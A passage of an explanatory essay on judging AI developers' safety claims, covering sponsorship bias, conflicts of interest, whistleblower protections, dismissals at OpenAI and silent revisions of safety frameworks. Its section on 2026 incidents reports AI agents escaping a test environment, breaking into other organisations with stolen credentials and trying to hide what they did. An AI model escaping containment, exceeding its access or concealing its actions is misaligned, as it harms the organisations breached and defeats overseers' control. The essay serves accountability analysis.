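The best measurement of the overall effect comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence. They collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sergio Sismondo notes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The results below are risk ratios, so 1.27 means that the outcome was 27% more frequent among the sponsored studies.

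| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

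If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Even if bias explained the whole difference, roughly four in five of the favourable sponsored results would have been favourable without sponsorship. This justifies giving sponsored research less weight, but not ignoring it. The figure on harms, which matters most for safety, is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

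Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. They concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a little stronger than their comparison can establish, since companies may also choose to fund trials of the drugs most likely to work. More recent figures are consistent with theirs but lack an independently funded comparison group. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

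The sponsored studies in the Cochrane review did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and they reported satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment) more often. This may be the review's most useful finding for readers of system cards, because it implies that a long and technically careful card may still be slanted. The last row of the table is also a reason to read a study's results before its summary.

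The 1.27 figure does not apply directly to AI. Drug companies must register many of their trials in advance and submit the data to a regulator, yet the bias persists. AI developers face much weaker requirements, so their bias could well be larger, but there is no comparable measurement from which to estimate it.

### What AI developers stand to gain

A frontier developer earns its revenue from the models it assesses, and a delay over safety gives its competitors time to catch up. A planned share listing adds to the pressure. Quartz (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was closing side projects and consolidating around its core products before a possible listing. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to the technology site TNW, saying that the company had not disbanded the team and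 that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). A reorganisation like this might weaken the assessments or improve them, and outsiders can't tell which from the organisation chart.

A stock market listing can also make a company more careful about what it says, because American securities law makes companies liable for materially false statements to investors. This gives them a reason to be accurate about dangers that could affect the share price, but less reason to be accurate about dangers that would mainly harm other people.

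Staff have a financial interest too. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. A safety researcher who owns shares gets richer if the next release goes ahead and does well. She may never think about this while writing her part of a system card, but the National Academies' point about unconscious influence applies to her as much as to a doctor.

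Developers also control much of the testing. They commonly decide which tests to run, how many attempts a model gets and which results to publish. To mark thousands of answers, they often use another AI model, which they choose and write the instructions for. A grader from the same model family may miss the same things as the model it marks. This is one reason to give little weight to Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude.

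### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of a mathematics test shows how a conflict of interest can stay hidden even from people who helped to create the test. The research organisation Epoch AI released the test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped to write its hundreds of new and very hard problems, and the best models of the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Around the same time Epoch revised its paper on the test to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

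Some of the mathematicians had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and its promise not to train models on them was verbal. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director at Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

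In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch used a different set of problems, OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, and the released model was not identical to the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's original announcement had also included a lower score that was close to Epoch's. But most people remembered the 25%, and although Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its revised paper, the funding attracted wide attention only in January 2025. Although FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, the case matters for safety claims because developers' safety frameworks depend on similar tests of ability.

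### When a statement costs the speaker

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that someone offers as proof of what they assert. One exception applies when the speaker can't testify and the statement, such as an admission of owing money, was so contrary to their own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court narrowed this exception to the self-incriminating parts of a confession, because people often mix damaging admissions with claims that help them. The same distinction applies when a developer announces that its model broke into another company's computers and that its staff responded quickly. Only the first claim is against the developer's interest, so the second deserves no more credit than any other reassurance.

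A company's admission is nearly always strong evidence that the bad event happened, because a company has little reason to invent one. Whether it is also evidence that the company is candid depends on how easily the company could have kept quiet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks a company is as likely to be candid as evasive. If the news is bound to come out, a candid company might disclose it 95% of the time and an evasive one 90%, so disclosure raises the reader's confidence that the company is candid from 50% to only about 51%. If the company could easily have hidden the news, the figures might be 90% and 20%, and disclosure would raise her confidence to about 82%.

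### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, got out of the environment where the company was testing them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI made its part public before the end of the month.

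The admission was quick, but it is only modest evidence of candour, because the victim had already disclosed the attack publicly and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI provided better evidence when it gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to its offices for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The groups examined internal records of the attack, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered that from its own servers.

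On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of them as early as April. The public had not been asking about those breaches, so Anthropic probably had more room to stay silent than OpenAI did. But the announcement came ten days after OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers, when every developer could expect questions about its tests, and the breaches had left traces on other people's machines. The gap of three months or more doesn't by itself show that Anthropic held the news back, because a company can take that long to notice a breach. The time between noticing the breaches and announcing them would be better evidence.

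OpenAI has since reviewed its agents' past activity, and around the start of October it said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access connected with its systems. It added that a notice does not always mean that anyone saw confidential information. Many of these organisations might never have found out otherwise, particularly since the agents had tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The notices are therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI was candid with the organisations concerned, though some came long after the event and private notices give the public very little information.

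A company deserves less credit for a disclosure that the law requires. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A developer that reports such an incident shows that it obeys the law, but an evasive company might also report it to avoid a fine.

### Employees as sources

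Employees can know things about a model that outsiders can't. Most of them also have good reasons to keep quiet, including their salaries, shares, friends at work and confidentiality agreements. An employee who criticises the company in public therefore usually loses something by doing so.

Criticizing OpenAI could once cost former employees a great deal of money. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He later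 told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what its researchers could publish about risks.

Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). Neither man is a neutral witness. Brundage left to work on AI policy outside the company, and people who join safety teams tend to be more worried than their colleagues to begin with. Their accounts of what they saw, such as limits on publishing, deserve more weight than their forecasts of disaster, which draw on much the same public evidence as everyone else's.

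In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported that they accused AI companies of retaliating against people who spoke out. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that bar criticism over risks, to set up channels for raising concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after those channels fail.

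SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but the law does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR as recipients.

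These protections matter to readers even when nobody is complaining, because an employee's silence is evidence only if she could have spoken. Take the hypothetical reader from earlier, who is 60% confident that a model meets its safety standard, and suppose that no employee objects to its release. If staff feel free to speak, they might stay silent about 90% of sound models and 40% of unsound ones, and their silence raises her confidence to about 77%. If they are afraid, the figures might be 97% and 85%, and it rises only to about 63%. (These figures are invented too.)

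### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff summoned the researchers in September and asked to see what was on their own phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with that person.

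OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that their investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They did not say what the breach was, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

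The researchers think OpenAI's reasons for firing them were a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that managers told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI's new model designs, and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They add that when Wang opened a sensitive email by accident, she told an executive.

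OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs secret and an obvious interest in not appearing to punish critics. The researchers have their reputations to protect, and would rather be seen as dissenters than as leakers. Their denials are specific enough for OpenAI to refute if they are false, but this counts only slightly in their favour, since they may expect the company to stay quiet for legal reasons. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a real rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

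Past cases don't settle the question either. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two disputed dismissals give more grounds for suspicion than one, but a company that really was strict about secrets would also have dismissed both researchers.

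In their open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and let staff talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it agreed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio of OpenAI's agreement is close to 1. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would be better evidence, because employees could rely on them and outsiders could notice if the company broke them.

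The dismissals may silence people, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones (CNBC, 2026). This is his account of private conversations, and he is a party to the dispute. Still, any employee who read about the phones would have reason to be more careful, and OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did that other staff should avoid. Until it does, outsiders should infer less from the silence of current employees.

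### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think developers lose nothing by warning about their models. Calling a model dangerously capable also implies that it is capable, which may attract customers and investors. Strict rules could also help the largest companies by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype.

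Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that the company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors', according to Gioino (2026), *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. If so, at least some of Anthropic's talk of danger serves its interests. But Gioino argues that the same talk harms the company with the general public, and notes that airlines long ago dropped the word "safe" from their advertising because it made people think of crashes. The polls she cites show that Americans distrust AI, but not that warnings caused the distrust, and Amodei disputes that warnings are the cause. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta want development to proceed at full speed, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, so they evidently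 don't regard alarm as good for business.

The companies' behaviour towards regulation is also mixed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed two California bills on independent verification of AI companies' safety. This fits the critics' theory, because large companies can afford such checks more easily than small ones. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. The heaviest duties in SB 53 also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares most newcomers. A company that wanted regulation purely as a barrier to competitors would have wanted a lower threshold.

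Even where the critics are right about the motive, the warning may still be true. But the motive makes it weaker evidence of danger, because a company that gains from a warning might issue it even if the danger weren't real. This affects broad warnings most. Saying "AI could be catastrophic" doesn't commit a company to anything, and a company that calls for the whole industry to slow down gives up less than one that slows down alone. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra was only partly against the company's interest, since it advertised the model's power but also led OpenAI to restrict features it could have sold.

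The marketing theory is weakest at explaining detailed admissions of failure. Customers are unlikely to be impressed to learn that 700 of a supplier's agents had joined an attack on another company, or that a developer had set up its tests so badly that its models broke into real organisations.

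## Whether AI developers keep their published safety commitments

Unlike an admission of failure, a developer's safety framework consists mostly of promises about the future. Outsiders can later compare these promises with the developer's conduct, sometimes without access to its models. Developers have published such promises since 2023, so some should have been kept by now.

### What a track record can show

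A kept promise is weak evidence of reliability if the company had nothing to gain by breaking it. In 2023, frontier developers promised the White House that they would report what their models can do. They all reported it, but they would have advertised it anyway. A company gives much better evidence when it holds back a finished model for a month because the model lacks a safeguard that the company's own framework requires.

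The record should also cover promises similar to the one being judged, since a developer that always publishes its system cards on time hasn't shown that it would stop training a model while its rivals carried on. Pressure on a company can also grow, so a promise it kept when it was small may be weak evidence of how it will behave just before a share listing. Some promises are too new to count either way, such as Altman's pledge in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI.

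Besides simply keeping or breaking a promise, a company may also keep it late. It may revise the promise openly, by telling readers which commitment changed and how, or silently, by making a material change that it leaves out of its own account of the new version. Or it may drop the promise, by ceasing to act on it without replacing it. An open revision can leave the public just as exposed to danger as a silent one, but it gives employees, customers and governments a chance to object, and it shows that the company was prepared to take the criticism.

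### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies agreed to eight voluntary AI commitments negotiated by the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publicly report their limitations. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

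In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

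| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. A zero on an indicator means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the average doesn't show that companies broke about half of their promises. The companies had promised to publish their work on just one of the eight commitments, so some companies may have kept other commitments privately.

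This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed that they met two of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have published more without helping thieves.

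The scores can also be too generous. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments, such as advancing privacy, were too vague to support a stricter test.

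The study's results on particular indicators are more informative than its ranking. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority. This pattern could mean that companies readily keep the promises that suit them, or only that they publicise those promises more.

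### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that looked much easier to check because it included a number. The company was starting a team called Superalignment to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years.

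OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. They said managers had routinely rejected its requests for more computing power. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

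Still, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant a fifth of the computing power in each of the four years, or very little until the last one. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that it had promised the computing power to the problem and not to one team. That reading is strained, because the announcement introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence.

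OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to ask the company, as their first question, whether it would honour its commitment of 20% to "research on AI safety", already a wider subject than superintelligence (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). The next day Altman posted that, "as we said last july", the company was committed to at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced in NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

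Altman's wording differed from OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. Under his wording, those existing efforts could count towards the 20%. OpenAI had not published a revised commitment, but the effect was much like a silent revision, because Altman presented an easier promise as the old one.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the promise on its strictest reading and publish the figures. It has far more computing power than it did in 2023, so a fifth of the original amount would now be a modest share of the total. For now, the evidence supports the narrower criticism that the team at the centre of the announcement did not get the resources readers would have expected.

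### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that Anthropic would need to have in place before its models reached certain capabilities. The company would pause scaling its models or delay releasing new ones if its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

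The policy seems to have influenced Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block content about chemical and biological weapons. It says it took such precautions when unsure whether its models had crossed the relevant thresholds. This counts in its favour, but Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the episode was not a severe test of its reliability.

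Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, loosened the pledge. Under the previous version, Anthropic would pause training if a new model proved as capable as one that required stricter security and that security was not yet in place. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The pledge therefore no longer applies when a rival is close behind, which is when pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

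In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
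2. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth.
3. No single company might be able to meet the policy's requirements for the most capable models. A report by the research organisation RAND, for example, said that it was not currently possible to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

These are serious reasons, but only the first is mainly about what Anthropic had learned from its models. Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that it probably could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It had hoped governments would be helping by then. So it made a pledge that depended on others' cooperation, and loosened it when they did not cooperate.

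Anthropic replaced the firmer commitments with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. The "low" rating discussed earlier comes from the August 2026 report in this series. These measures give outsiders more information, but they don't commit the company to stopping anything.

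People disagree about how binding the old pledge was. In a personal post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A reader replied in a comment that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Two outside researchers, Williams and Freund, similarly describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

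Because of the escape clause, Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy by revising it. But if employees encouraged people to hold the company to the pledge, those people had reason to rely on it and now have reason to rely less on the next one. Anthropic did, however, announce the loosening and explain it at length before reaching the later thresholds. thezvi, who criticised the new policy, credited the company for this, writing that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

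An earlier weakening of the same pledge got less attention. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and found that Anthropic had already replaced the general commitment to pause in version 2.0, published in October 2024. The company instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. Some narrower commitments to pause survived until version 3.0. Anthropic published a list of changes with version 2.0, but Zhu found no mention of this one.

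### How often companies leave out a change

To measure how often this happens, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. He found 43 versions, counting files that a company replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven.

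He counted a change as material if it altered any of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is (for example, "will" becoming "may")
- what the company will disclose
- what the company must do in response to a result

For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn by reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as its list of changes or its announcement. The change was *announced* if this reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partly announced* if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group of commitments it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was *silent*. The silent revision rate, on Zhu's strict reading, is:

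silent revision rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

The companies published an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent, 134 partly announced and 140 announced. The strict rate of undisclosed changes is about 64% (252 of 392), which falls to 30% (118 of 392) if partly announced changes count as disclosed.

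| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
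| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |

Whether 64% or 30% is the better figure depends on how useful partial announcements are, and some are not useful. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with an example, a doubling of the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024. In version 3.0 it removed the example and referred only to acceleration from "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which would lead most readers to expect a more precise threshold, but this one became less precise. Microsoft announced that it was "adjusting" how often it reviewed its framework when it lengthened the interval from six months to twelve.

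Some of the unannounced changes concern outside scrutiny that would help the public. OpenAI's first framework committed the company to continue enabling external research and government access to its models. The second version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes omitted this change.

Companies also tended to loosen the commitments they changed. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies gave an account of their changes, they left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings, on the strict reading.

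Zhu counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, but leaving those cases out only reduces the 75% to 70%. The 75% also excludes 173 new commitments that the companies added. If they are included, fewer than half of all the material changes were weakenings. A simple count cannot show whether a framework became weaker overall, since one lost promise to pause may matter more than ten new promises to hold meetings. The difference in silence nearly disappears on the lenient reading, under which 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings went unmentioned. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear that they had weakened something.

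Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first pass and ran the reliability checks, although their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models often disagreed with Zhu's final codes about whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". After he re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

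Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a list of changes may describe the ones they worked on and care about, and miss the rest. Whatever the reason, someone relying on the list won't learn about the missing changes. Anthropic openly described the loosened pledge to pause in its account of version 3.0, which ran to more than 14,000 words, but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

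### Late documents at Google and xAI

Sixteen companies, including Google and Elon Musk's xAI, promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google had published its first framework a few days before the Seoul summit and published a second in time for Paris. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and said it would release an updated version within three months. According to Zhu's records, xAI published only a slightly altered draft before 20 August, more than three months after that deadline.

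Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" release in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its shorter equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was meeting them. The dispute is partly about whether making an experimental model available to everyone counts as releasing it. Readers who want to know whether a model is safe need the card when they can start using the model, whatever the company calls the release. xAI left a longer gap that summer, releasing Grok 4 in July and publishing its model card in August.

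All these documents were published late, but they now exist. Google's current framework, version 3.1, dates from April 2026 and has the lowest silent revision rate in the table. Google strengthened ten commitments in this version and weakened six, making it one of the few revisions with more commitments strengthened than weakened. Google did not fully announce any of the six weakenings.

xAI's current framework dates from 30 June 2026. The company has published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them, and a reader has to compare the documents line by line. In the latest revision, 24 of the 34 changes to existing commitments weakened or removed something. The previous version, for instance, set a numerical limit for releasing a model, which had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI replaced this undemanding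 limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. It had published that previous version two days before California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish a framework, came into force. The existence of a framework at xAI is therefore no longer good evidence that the company keeps voluntary promises.

### When a promise ought to change

Developers can reasonably reply that rigid promises are unwise because the field changes so fast. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were mostly chatbots, but they can now use computers and carry out long tasks. A company that stuck to its old tests might pause over a harmless model or, worse, release a dangerous one because it had passed an obsolete test. A competent developer will therefore make some revisions to its framework.

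However, a promise is useful to other people mainly because it limits what the company may do when keeping it becomes inconvenient. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, it has told them little more than what it currently intends. So it matters whether a developer changes a commitment because it has learned something about the danger or because the commitment has become inconvenient. If new knowledge were the main cause, we might expect a larger share of the changes to tighten commitments than Zhu found. Zhu's finding is only weak evidence against that explanation, since developers may have promised too much in their first frameworks out of ignorance.

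Competition is a harder case. A careful developer that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one, so there can be a good safety argument for not pausing. But developers could foresee this problem when they made their promises, and they could have stated the exception prominently from the start. OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, when the second version of its framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI included this in its list of changes. The exception weakens the promise, but people can see in advance when the safeguards might change.

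A company that revises its commitments honestly would publish the changes well before any release they affect. It would put the old and new wording of each changed commitment side by side, say whether the new one is stronger or weaker, and give the reason. It would also say whether any model it has built or is about to release would have failed the old rule. That disclosure would be especially informative, because a company that has moved a threshold to let a product through would have to admit it or lie.

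Much of this takes little effort, and companies already do parts of it. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every change for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these smaller revisions in full. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Even the marked-up copy did not make clear whether those two strengthened or weakened the policy, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. SB 53 only requires them to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework.

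Companies can report unwelcome changes plainly. In its 2026 list of changes, Meta wrote that its response to a model in the high-risk category went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Readers can check such a list only if the company keeps the old versions of the document available. Anthropic publishes a list of changes for a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether that list is complete.

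## What makes a safety claim checkable

Zhu could count how often developers weakened their promises because the promises were in writing and the old wording survived. Outsiders have much less evidence with which to check many safety claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), written by nearly sixty people, several of them then at OpenAI, argued that companies' ethical principles were not enough because outsiders could not tell whether a company was acting on them. It called for developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and arguments.

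Under this definition, a claim has to be precise but doesn't have to be proven. A company's promise to follow its published data protocols is verifiable, since somebody could compare the protocols with its records. A promise to act in society's interests is too broad to check in this way. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that air passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. With recent crashes in mind, the group conceded that even these safeguards can fail.

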